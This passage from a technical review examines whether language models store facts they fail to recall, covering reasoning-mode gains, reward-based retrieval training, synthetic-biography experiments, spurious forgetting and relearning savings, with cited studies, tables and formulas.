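| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 2% |

The strongest models had few unencoded facts (about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro), so their figures in the last column are rough. GPT-5-mini had about 360, so it is the most informative case. If inference and guessing would also have recovered 19% of its encoded facts, they would explain 19 of the 52 percentage points and leave 33 for recall.

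That calculation probably overstates the role of recall, because the encoded facts were easier to recover. A model may already answer three of the four closed-book questions about an encoded fact correctly, so thinking only has to correct the last one for the fact to count as known, whereas it may have to correct all four for a fact the model has never stored. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40% to 50% of the facts that were not known. It would be fairer to compare individual questions that the model always got wrong without thinking.

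The rates also count only gains. Calderon and colleagues mention that some facts a model knows without thinking become unknown when it thinks, but their profiles still count those facts as known. Hypermnesia is defined by a net improvement, so showing it would require subtracting these losses from the gains.

They also report that thinking produces the largest gains where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. The model already recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, which left little to gain. Of the encoded facts it had failed to recall directly, thinking recovered about 73% of the popular ones and 55% of the rare ones. For GPT-5, thinking added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, a little over 70% of the missing facts in both cases. Thinking narrows the gaps between rare and popular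 facts and between reverse and direct questions, but it does not seem to work especially well on rare facts.

### Recall or inference

Calderon and colleagues consider three ways in which thinking could help: more varied answers, inference from other facts, and better recall. They test the first by measuring how consistently a model answers correctly. More varied guesses might raise a model from zero right answers in eight attempts to two, but not to seven. In the models trained to think, thinking raised both the share of questions with at least one right answer and the share answered correctly nearly every time. This rules out variety as the main cause in those models.

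The Gemma 3 models have no such training, so the researchers prompted them to reason first. The three larger models then gave at least one right answer more often but were consistently right less often, as would happen if their guesses were more varied. GPT-4.1, also prompted to reason, improved slightly on both measures. These models also differ in size and training data, so the contrast only suggests that such training matters.

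Consistency cannot separate recall from inference, because a model that infers an answer may infer it every time. Calderon and colleagues favor recall as the explanation because the facts are simple and need no deduction. But a model can reach even a simple fact indirectly, as in the kings of Nepal example. The finding that thinking recovers fewer unencoded facts does not settle the matter either, because, as they acknowledge, a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

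Recall still seems a better explanation than inference for much of the gain in models trained to think. The strongest evidence is the filler result, where accuracy rose without any written facts or steps. The difference between encoded and unencoded facts also supports recall. It is unknown how much inference contributes, but testing the models with and without thinking on events after their training ended would help measure this.

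A right answer after step-by-step reasoning is weaker evidence that a fact is stored than the same answer given directly, because the model may have inferred it. How much weaker depends on the question. A model should not be able to infer a birthday from other stored facts, so a consistently right answer is hard to explain unless the date is stored. A right answer about the venue of Oasis's first gig is weaker evidence, since a model might infer it from stored facts about Manchester's clubs.

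### Reasoning and the first-token cue

If first-token cues and reasoning both help a model recall stored facts, they should tend to correct the same errors. Sok and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For each question the model had got wrong, they sampled 16 answers with reasoning but no cue.

| Model | Cue-corrected errors solved by reasoning | All errors solved by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
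| Llama-3.1 8B | 77% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 62% | 47% |

The overlap is 18 and 15 percentage points larger than if the two methods were unrelated. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that reasoning could solve, but only 27% (8B) and 34% (70B) of those it could not.

Sok and colleagues treat one right answer in 16 as a sign that the fact is encoded, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. The WikiProfile test for encoding is much stricter, since thinking is off and more than half of the graded responses must be right.

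The looser criterion matters because guessing would also produce an overlap. If a question has five plausible answers that begin with different tokens, the first token is enough to identify the right one, and 16 random guesses will include it 97% of the time. If it has thousands of plausible answers, both methods will usually fail. The two methods would succeed on the same questions even if the model had stored none of the answers.

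The Llama models were also prompted to reason, like the Gemma models in which reasoning mainly made answers more varied. Sok and colleagues found a matching pattern in the Gemma 3 family. Models with at least 1 billion parameters did slightly better with 16 reasoned attempts than with the cue. They did much worse than with the cue when given one reasoned attempt or 16 attempts without reasoning. Reasoning thus helped repeated sampling produce the right answer, but someone still had to know which of the 16 answers was correct.

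## Training a model to recall what it has stored

Practising recall, which psychologists call *retrieval practice*, often helps people remember something better than studying it again does. Developers can train a language model similarly by having it attempt factual questions and rewarding correct answers. If the model then does better on questions it never practised, it may already have stored those answers, because the training did not supply them. But its score can also rise because it words its answers more clearly or guesses better. A model can also fail to answer questions about some facts that it can recite word for word, even after training on similar questions.

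### Retrieval practice in people

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. The final test came five minutes, two days or a week later.

| Time before the final test | Recalled after rereading | Recalled after practising recall |
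|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

In a second experiment, some students read a passage about 14 times over four periods. Others read it about three times in one period and then took three recall tests. After a week, the first group remembered 40% of the passage and the second 61%, although the first group had been more confident of remembering it.

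Practice without feedback cannot give students new information, because they see again only what they manage to write down, which was about 70% of the passage in this study. The practice must therefore have made their existing memories easier to recall later. But the final test covered the same passage they had practised, whereas the test for language models requires practice on some facts to improve recall of others.

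### Why the facts must be unpractised

Training on a question can teach a model the answer, even if the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". Training rewards a lucky guess, which makes that answer more likely. Better results on practised questions therefore don't show whether the model recalled an old fact or learned a new one. If the test questions cover facts that the model didn't practise, the improvement must come from something it had already stored, or from better guessing or better presentation of its answers.

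Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *TELLME*, also use the name "test-enhanced learning", but for a method that teaches new facts. They trained models on medical abstracts and financial news, adding three questions and answers to each text. Another model wrote the answers, which by design went beyond the text. This raised average scores on medical and financial tests by more than training on the texts first and the questions afterwards. But the training supplied both the texts and the answers, so the gains are not evidence of what the models had stored before.

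### Right-or-wrong rewards

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ran a much closer test of recall. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The three main models, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, had 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each training question, the model gave five short answers without reasoning first, and a larger Qwen model awarded each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same question:

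$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the five rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one of the five answers is right, its $A_i$ is 2 and each wrong answer has an $A_i$ of −0.5. If all five are wrong, every $A_i$ is 0 and the question contributes nothing to training.

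To keep practised facts out of the test, Yang and colleagues searched the training set for the questions most similar to each test question. They removed the test question if a model judged that any of these asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 511 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA.

They compared training with the rewards to training on the correct answers, training on pairs of right and wrong answers, and training on right answers that the model had generated. The next table shows accuracy on the test questions, averaged over the three models. PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA's questions are especially difficult.

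| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 55.9% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Correct answers | 26.2% | 57.3% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Right and wrong pairs | 25.5% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| The model's own right answers | 29.7% | 59.5% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Rewards | 39.1% | 65.2% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

Training with rewards raised accuracy by a relative average of about 27% across all four question sets and three models. Without SimpleQA, the average relative gain was 36%, or about 10 percentage points. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training on one question set usually improved accuracy on the others too, except when SimpleQA was involved.

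Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage of rewards to the model learning from its own current answers, wrong as well as right. The results for Natural Questions and TriviaQA support this. On PopQA, however, training on the correct answers produced about four-fifths of the gain that rewards did, so a large part of that gain did not depend on the model's own attempts.

### Which wrong answers the training corrected

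Yang and colleagues also looked at the questions each model had got wrong under greedy decoding, and counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples before training. On Natural Questions, the trained models corrected about 84% of the errors where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times, and about 52% where it had appeared 9 to 16 times. When it had never appeared, they still corrected 6% to 13%.

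The model needed little help to recall answers in the most frequent group, because it already produced them in more than half of its samples. Greedy decoding could miss these answers because their probability was split among several first tokens, as with St Basil's Cathedral.

The group with no right answers in 128 samples is more interesting, but more sampling might still have produced some, since 128 failures are compatible with a chance of success of up to 2.3% per sample. Yang and colleagues think that some of these facts were stored but deeply suppressed. Some corrections could also be luck, since training changes which plausible answer a model is most likely to give, and the new answer will occasionally be right. The study had no control facts to show how often this happens.

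Results from repeated sampling were similar. One or two samples from a trained model succeeded about as often as 16 or 32 from the same model before training. At 256 samples, the gap between the model's success rates before and after training was much smaller. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly moved probability towards answers the model could already produce. This describes the change in its outputs well, but it doesn't establish that the facts were stored, because guessing alone can produce a high success rate when the model has 256 attempts.

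The most useful training questions were those for which the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Sets of the same size produced 70% of that gain when the right answer had appeared 3 to 64 times, and 31% when it had appeared more often. The model answers each question 40 times during training, so even an answer with a 0.5% chance per sample has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once and being rewarded.

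Some of those rewards may have taught the model new facts by reinforcing lucky guesses, but that cannot explain the improvement on the test questions, which were about other facts. Since less than a fifth of the data was enough for most of the gain, the model seems to have learned something general about answering questions.

### Format, hedging and guessing

The model partly learned to give answers that the automatic grader could recognise as right. Yang and colleagues had people mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, an improvement of 14. The people accepted 56 and 64, an improvement of 8. The improvements differ because the grader wrongly rejected 11 answers before training and 5 after.

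In this check, the grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, which supports Yang and colleagues' claim that the models had not learned to trick it. But the check also suggests that the main results overstate the improvement in recall. The size of the overstatement is very uncertain because the check covered only 100 answers from each stage.

Another result makes it less likely that the gains come entirely from better formatting. When the researchers rewarded only answers that exactly matched the reference, the average gain on Natural Questions fell from 14 points to 2. They attribute the drop to scarce rewards, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. If the models had mainly learned to format their answers, exact matching should have taught them to do so at least as well.

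Format can matter even more when a model reasons before it answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA to train a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its accuracy rose by 27.1 percentage points when answers had to match the reference exactly, but by only 9.9 when another model first extracted the answer from the response. With extraction, accuracy also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically reliable.

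The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer but not clearly better. When training corrected an error, the right answer often just appeared earlier in the reasoning. Ma and Hewitt suspect that the model sometimes guesses more accurately after a little reasoning.

Training could also raise a score by reducing hedging. A model that says it is unsure earns no reward, so training encourages it to give its best guess. If the model could already have given the right answer, training has made it more willing to answer without improving its recall. Yang and colleagues told the models to reply with a single name or other short answer, which should limit hedging, but their two grades do not separate refusals from wrong answers.

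Better guessing is harder to rule out, because practising thousands of questions can teach a model what kinds of answers a question set tends to have. Yang and colleagues also kept test questions that shared an answer with a training question, as long as they asked about a different fact. A model rewarded for answering "Paris" to one question might give that answer more readily to another. But models trained directly on the correct answers could have benefited from shared answers in the same way, and they improved by little more than a point on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Shared answers are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the rewarded models' gains on those two datasets.

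A test gives better evidence of recall when its answers are almost impossible to guess. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, rewarded models for correct answers to ordinary factual questions, then tested them on personal details from a public archive, excluding those that followed an obvious pattern. In the largest model, the share of these details that appeared in at least one of several samples rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. Its refusal rate did not change, so less hedging cannot explain the rise. The researchers also tracked invented details throughout the smallest model's training, and it never produced one.

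Zhang and Mireshghallah reported each model's results from the point in training where it did best, which somewhat inflates the gains. Still, the answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses, and they did not appear in the training questions. The result makes it more plausible that rewards also improved recall in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

The lack of improvement on SimpleQA needs a separate explanation. The models answer only 4% of its questions correctly, so they seldom earn a reward when trained on them. But training on the other question sets didn't help much with SimpleQA either. The models may not have stored most of the facts it tests, or may have stored them in a form that this training doesn't help them recall.

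### Facts a model can recite but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created clear examples of facts in such a form. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose these details at random, except for the place of work, which was determined by the employer. They then generated a six-sentence biography of each person, using about 50 templates per sentence. These *synthetic biographies* let researchers control exactly what a model reads about each fact, and the random details make most answers very hard to guess.

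Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half. If the models had stored the facts in a usable form during the first stage, they should have learned how to answer during the second.

Training on questions did not teach the model to recall what it had stored when each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The model had memorised the text almost perfectly and could answer the practised questions, but it got only 9.7% of the test questions right. Larger models, more passes through the text and different settings for the question training did not solve the problem. The main exception was birth dates, which always came directly after the name, at 33% correct. There were 67,200 possible dates, so these correct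 answers cannot have been luck.

Varying the text raised accuracy substantially. Accuracy reached 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. It reached 41% when only the wording differed, and 70% when the same six sentences were shuffled five ways.

Probes of the models' internal states suggested why. In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences rather than from the person's name. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains the name but none of those sentences. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could nearly always identify the employer right after the person's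 name.

Whether the model has stored the employer depends on what counts as storing it. The model can produce the name after the right text, and with 263 companies to choose from, it is very unlikely to be guessing. It would therefore pass the kind of context test that Calderon and colleagues used, and by that standard the fact is available but not accessible from the question. But if storing the fact requires a direct link from this person to this employer, the model may never have learned it, as with the reversal curse.

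The first reading is more useful for interpreting failures because it explains why the model can recite the answer. Tulving and Thomson's principle also fits, because the cue that works is the text that was present when the model learned the fact. A model's failure to answer after practice is therefore weak evidence that it never stored the fact.

Training on other people's biographies also affected how the model stored these. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and trained the model on questions about only the added people. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary books and encyclopedia articles instead did not help in the same way. Because the biographies were added during the original training, they changed how the model stored the facts rather than recovering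 facts it had already stored badly.

### What later experiments changed

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) used similar biographies and also found that varied text was crucial for usable knowledge. However, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how much paraphrasing helps, and that some of the leading ones used only biographical facts.

Models can sometimes use facts they have memorised by rote. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught models 500 invented facts of five kinds by repeating pairs of names with a meaningless marker between them. For example, a marker might stand for "mother" and link a person's name to their mother's. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the facts.

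Practising facts with a single wording improved accuracy on differently worded questions in all eight models tested. One 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 36% to 76% after practising 50 facts of each kind. In one test with facts about authors, practising just one fact was enough to reach about 75%.

These results limit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding but don't contradict it. Wu and colleagues started with models that already understood ordinary language and placed each answer almost directly after the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies put several sentences between a person's name and most of the details, which gave the model other text to learn from.

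Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated storage from recall more cleanly. They first trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries. They trained one copy only on statements, and the other on the same facts written as statements, questions, commands and other forms. They then trained both copies identically on new countries, using only statements such as "The capital of X is Y."

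Both copies completed the new statements correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", an exact form neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, and the other copy gave it 97.7% of the time. Practice with other facts had therefore made the new ones easier to recall, even though it came before the model learned them.

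Practice helped even when the answers were wrong. In another version, the researchers paired each country with the wrong capital during the first stage, and accuracy on the list form still reached 63.9%. When the practice used currencies instead of capitals, accuracy reached 90%. The model evidently learned how to respond to a form of question and could then apply this to facts it learned later.

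Jang and colleagues also recovered capitals without further training. They copied the model's internal state from just before it answered a statement about one country, and inserted it while the model was responding to a list item about another. Accuracy rose from zero to 95.1%, almost as high as when the state came from a statement about the same country. A state from a statement about a different country could not have supplied the missing capital, so the model must already have stored it.

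This is stronger evidence of storage than an improved score on real questions, but the models were small and the facts artificial. Practice also helped with some forms more than others. Accuracy on prompts such as "X's capital is" rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%, although the same model could complete the original statements almost perfectly.

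## Forgotten facts that come back, and faster relearning

When a language model gets a question wrong, researchers can't tell whether it ever learned the answer. They can remove this uncertainty by teaching a model some facts, checking that it can recall them, and then training it on other material until it no longer can. The later training must have either erased the facts or made them inaccessible. If the model then recalls a fact without being retaught, the fact must have survived. If the model relearns a fact faster than it learns a comparable new one, that is subtler evidence that the fact survived.

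### Practising some old facts restores others

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *spurious forgetting* for a drop in performance without a loss of knowledge. They trained a model from scratch on synthetic biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people. Next they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 small weight updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

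To find out what knowledge remained, they took copies of the model from many points in this training, briefly retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored almost 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%. The retraining did not include the tested answers, so the model must still have stored nearly all of them while it was getting most of the questions wrong.

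Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of *task alignment*, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of task. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed while it learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that task alignment affects only the first few tokens of an answer, which would explain why a little training can destroy or restore it. But "task alignment" is mostly a label for what the model lost, and doesn't explain how learning about new people could hide facts about old ones.

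### Facts that return without practice

Old facts can also return while a model trains only on other facts. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, taught language models 23 types of fact, one type after another, in repeated cycles. Recall of one type sometimes collapsed after the model learned another, then recovered at the next step, when the model learned a third. Most collapses followed training on a type with few possible answers, such as continents, which had seven. When the researchers mixed several types in each step, the collapses became shallower and rarer.

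Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, produced such a recovery under controlled conditions and worked out a cause. They trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each kind of detail, such as birthplace or employer, they randomly assigned half the possible answers to each group. If someone in group A was born in Boston, for instance, nobody in group B was. Once the model could recall everything, they trained it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

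In a standard transformer, recall of group A's facts fell to about 54% by step 30, climbed to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%. The model saw none of these facts during this time, and because they were random details, it could not have worked them out from other people's biographies. The facts it recalled again must therefore have remained stored in the model when recall fell.

Most experiments used a simpler transformer that had attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Its recall of group A fell to 12% and recovered only partly. Even at the lowest point, the right answer ranked first among the answers in group A's half for 86% of the facts. Each half contained at least 63 answers, so chance would give less than 2%. In the example, the model still ranked Boston above the other cities in its half, but now ranked it below cities from the other half.

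Recall of group B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly instead of collapsing. The sudden loss therefore depended on the new answers being concentrated in one half. Similarly, the collapses that Cao and colleagues reported followed facts with few possible answers.

### How a shared shift hides old facts

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a two-layer network that links *keys*, which stand for questions, to answers. Questions about different people's birthplaces are nearly identical except for the name, so the keys have a common part:

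$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that all keys share, $e_i$ is the part specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. The first layer turns a key into an internal state, and the second layer maps that state to the answer.

Training on a new fact changes the first layer, which also moves the internal states of the old facts. As in Gershman and colleagues' formula for a linear layer, each state moves in proportion to the resemblance between its key and the new one. The specific parts of the keys are random and barely resemble each other, so the resemblance between any two keys is about $\alpha$. The state $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ therefore changes at the rate

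$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old states move together in the same direction. Because the new answers all lie in one half, the movement favours that half for every question. Group A's answers lose to it, but the differences between A's facts remain. If the new answers come from both halves, their pushes mostly cancel out.

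The recovery depends on *normalisation*, a standard transformer operation that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part of the state specific to each fact shrinks as the shared shift grows. For example, if the specific part has length 1 and the shift has length 2 at right angles to it, the whole state has length $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Rescaling the state to length 1 shortens the specific part to about 0.45.

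At first, this shift helps the model with the new facts, because it has not yet learned their answers and shrinking its wrong guesses reduces its errors. Once it has learned the right answers, the shift suppresses those too, so further training reduces the shift. The same shift affects the old facts, so they become accessible again. When the researchers removed normalisation from the small model, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

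### Removing the shift

If the shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. For each kind of detail, such as birthplace, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the transformer's scores for the possible answers across all of group A's facts, then subtracted that average from each fact's scores. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall to 99% in the standard transformer and made it almost perfect in the simpler one. The subtraction was the same for everyone's birthplace, so it could not have supplied any one person's, and the model must have retained those details.

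The team then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text. The old facts were 422 real facts, 87% of which the model recalled at the start. For the new facts, the team randomly assigned real companies, cities, countries and languages to 250 invented people. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although the model was not being trained on them. In nearly all the cases it had been getting wrong, the model already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but it ranked even higher some continuation that was not an answer. Training on the new documents taught it to give an answer at that point in the sentence. Recall then fell to 28% by step 80, when the model had learned only 3% of the new facts. By step 400 it had learned 90% of the new facts, and recall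 of the old ones was 38%.

The old questions varied too much in wording for the researchers to subtract one average. Instead, they calculated how each weight matrix had changed since the start of this training and removed the single strongest direction of the change. They also tried this in the models they had trained from scratch. The next table shows recall of the old facts at the lowest point of each collapse.

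| Model | No change | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-layer network | 17% | about 100% | 17% |
| Transformer with attention layers only | 12% | 57% | 12% |
| Standard transformer | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 1B, trained on invented people | 28% | 77% | 28% |

The edit partly restores the original weights, which contained the facts. Undoing the whole change would prove nothing, because it would just bring back the original model. But the direction removed from OLMo accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, and removing an equally large random direction had no effect. The edited model also recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the point in training when it knew as many new ones. So the edit does more than return the model to an earlier point in training. The edit is still weaker evidence than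 subtracting an average, because it might put back some information about individual facts.

OLMo's old facts did not recover when it learned the manufacturers of real products instead. Recall fell from 73% at step 80 to 55% at step 400. Removing the strongest direction raised these figures to 88% and 79%, so the failure to recover during training did not show that the model had lost the facts. Palit and colleagues think the shift persisted because it remained useful, since the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

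### When the facts themselves wear away

The slow decline after the recovery has a different cause. By chance, an old key resembles some new keys slightly more than others, so training also moves each old state in its own direction. These small movements build up, and nothing in the training reverses them. When the small network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new fact about twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

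Removing the shift cannot repair this damage. In the small network, removing the shift restored recall to 100% at the lowest point of the collapse but only to 91% after about 1,000 steps. Blocking the shift at every step prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, no better than the 51% it recalled without the blocking.

Continuing to train on some of the old facts also protected the others, mainly from temporary loss. Keeping 16 of the network's 128 old facts in training raised its lowest recall of the rest from 17% to 50%, but raised its final recall only from 54% to 62%. Zheng and colleagues' retraining probably worked so well because most of their model's loss was temporary.

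Palit and colleagues regard only the slow erosion as true forgetting. It is more likely to be a real loss, but a fact that stays missing after the shift is gone may still have left a trace too weak to produce an answer. Faster relearning is one way to detect such a trace.

### Savings in people

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this test in his 1885 book *Memory*. He memorised rows of meaningless syllables, waited, and learned them again. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment in 2015, and learning a row of 13 syllables took 30 to 32 attempts on average, according to Crump Lab's *Memory I*. The work a person saves when relearning something, compared with learning something new, is called *savings*. If $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of attempts needed for a new row and $N_{\text{old}}$ the number needed for a forgotten one, then

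$$\text{savings} = \frac{N_{\text{new}} - N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

A person who needs 30 attempts for a new row and 20 for a forgotten one has savings of 33%. Andy Matuschak, in notes on the book, quotes Ebbinghaus as requiring comparison with "a similar but entirely new series". The time the old row first took is a poor baseline, because the person may since have become better at memorising syllables.

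In the 1970s Thomas Nelson improved the comparison. People learned number–noun pairs and later took a test. Nelson then showed them some of the pairs they had missed and shuffled others to make new pairs. Someone who had missed 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR might now have to learn 44–CHAIR. The old and new pairs contained equally familiar items, so any advantage for the old ones had to come from the link between number and noun. In 1978 Nelson found savings even for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise.

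Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, suspected that the method had favoured savings because people had learned the pairs by practising recall, which the relearning test also required. They therefore had 35 students learn 20 pairs by practising recognition instead. Two to four weeks later, the students took recall and recognition tests, then studied a mixture of old and shuffled pairs once. The table shows how many pairs they could then recall within eight seconds.

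| Result before relearning | Old pairs recalled | Shuffled pairs recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recalled nor recognised | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| Recognised but not recalled | 60.0% | 27.3% |

The students relearned even the unrecognised pairs better than they learned the shuffled ones. The old link between 44 and BOOK may have made 44–CHAIR harder to learn, which would exaggerate the savings. But the old link could interfere only if some trace of it remained, so the conclusion that a trace survived still holds.

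Groninger and Groninger suggest that seeing a pair again may bring back the thought that once connected its two items. A student who had linked 49 and MONEY through the gold rush of 1849 might not remember the gold rush when shown 49 alone, but might when shown both. If so, relearning provides a cue as well as strengthening the memory trace.

### Why relearning needs a matched comparison

A model can also learn something faster because earlier training was useful in general. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to simulate the language switch of children adopted from abroad. Models that had started with German reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than models that had started with French. The German-first models had never learned French, so their faster learning cannot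 be savings.

When the models later returned to their lost first language, they relearned it 14% faster than models with no early exposure to it. The same general benefit could explain this difference, so Plantinga and colleagues also compared them with models that had started with a related language. The models that had started with the lost language itself still learned it faster.

The comparison has to be even closer for a single fact. A model may more quickly learn that a person works for a company because it has seen the person's name, the company's name or many sentences of the same form, even if it has stored no link between the person and the company.

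Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment around this problem. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium, and gave copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model different histories with each fact:

- In the learned history, the model read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- In the control history, it read Myrorak's registry code and that zoridium is the element of something else, Dalooq. It saw both names in similar sentences but never the link between them.
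- In the wrong history, it read that Myrorak's element is queltrium, so it practised answering the same question with a different answer.

Zhou rotated the facts among the histories, so that each fact could be compared with itself across histories. All the copies then trained on the same 3,000 or so new facts, without repeating the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou taught the copies the correct facts again, using two new sentences for each fact, and tested them with other wordings.

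The measure was how much the model came to favour the right answer over the seven other possible answers to that kind of question. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer among the eight, then

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the savings are the rise in $L$ for learned facts minus the rise for control facts. Zhou averaged the rise over the early part of relearning, from 1 to 16 updates. Subtracting each history's starting value means that a head start does not count directly as faster learning.

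The main experiment used 192 facts that Zhou had not used to set up the method. The savings averaged 0.177, which means that relearning multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large for a learned fact as for a control fact. The savings were reliably above zero in all three repetitions. In the experiment with all three histories, a model with the wrong history showed no advantage over the control (average difference −0.002). Practice with the question alone therefore does not seem to explain the result, though the wrong answer may have interfered enough to hide a small benefit from that practice.

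Zhou also estimates that earlier learning saved about 0.7 of the roughly four updates needed to teach a completely new fact, or 18%. This figure counts updates until the right answer reaches a probability of 90%, so unlike the main measure it includes any head start. The learned facts had a head start because the model had only partly forgotten them, and their $L$ was still about 0.4 higher than that of the control facts when relearning began. Zhou tried to force deeper forgetting, but this damaged the whole model too badly to be useful.

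The savings stayed positive after two statistical adjustments for the head start, but both adjustments depend on having enough learned and control facts with similar starting points. The result is therefore good evidence that the link itself left a trace that speeds relearning. It is not yet evidence of savings for facts a model has completely stopped favouring, which Nelson's experiments came closer to showing in people.

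### What this means for ordinary wrong answers

These experiments show that a model can lose access to facts very quickly while retaining most of them. If an earlier version of a model reliably answered a question and a later version does not, a recall failure is a serious possibility, especially if the later training was on a narrow set of answers. Developers could train the model on other questions it used to answer and check whether the missing answer returns before teaching that answer again.

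For most wrong answers, there is no record that the model ever knew the fact. The experiments start with stored facts and measure how many survive, so they cannot show how many of a model's ordinary errors concern facts it once stored. A single shared shift also seems unlikely to account for most ordinary errors. If it did, practice on some questions should restore most of the other answers, as it did for Zheng and colleagues. But after Yang and colleagues trained models with rewards, the models still got most of the unpractised questions from Natural Questions wrong. The remaining errors may concern missing facts, or stored facts that are inaccessible for reasons specific to each one.

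To test ordinary errors for savings, researchers could teach a model the facts it got wrong and measure whether it learns them faster than facts it cannot have stored. This is easier to test in a model than in a person, because every attempt can start from an identical copy. Fair comparison facts are hard to find, however. Real facts may be easier to learn than invented ones for the same reason that they are easier to guess, so real events from after the training data ends would be a better comparison.

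Even with a good match, the test would provide little evidence about any single error. Zhou's savings were less than one update and appeared only in averages over 192 facts. An effect of that size could show that a model has stored some of the facts in a large group it gets wrong, but not which ones.

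## Feeling of knowing: whether a model can tell its own two kinds of failure

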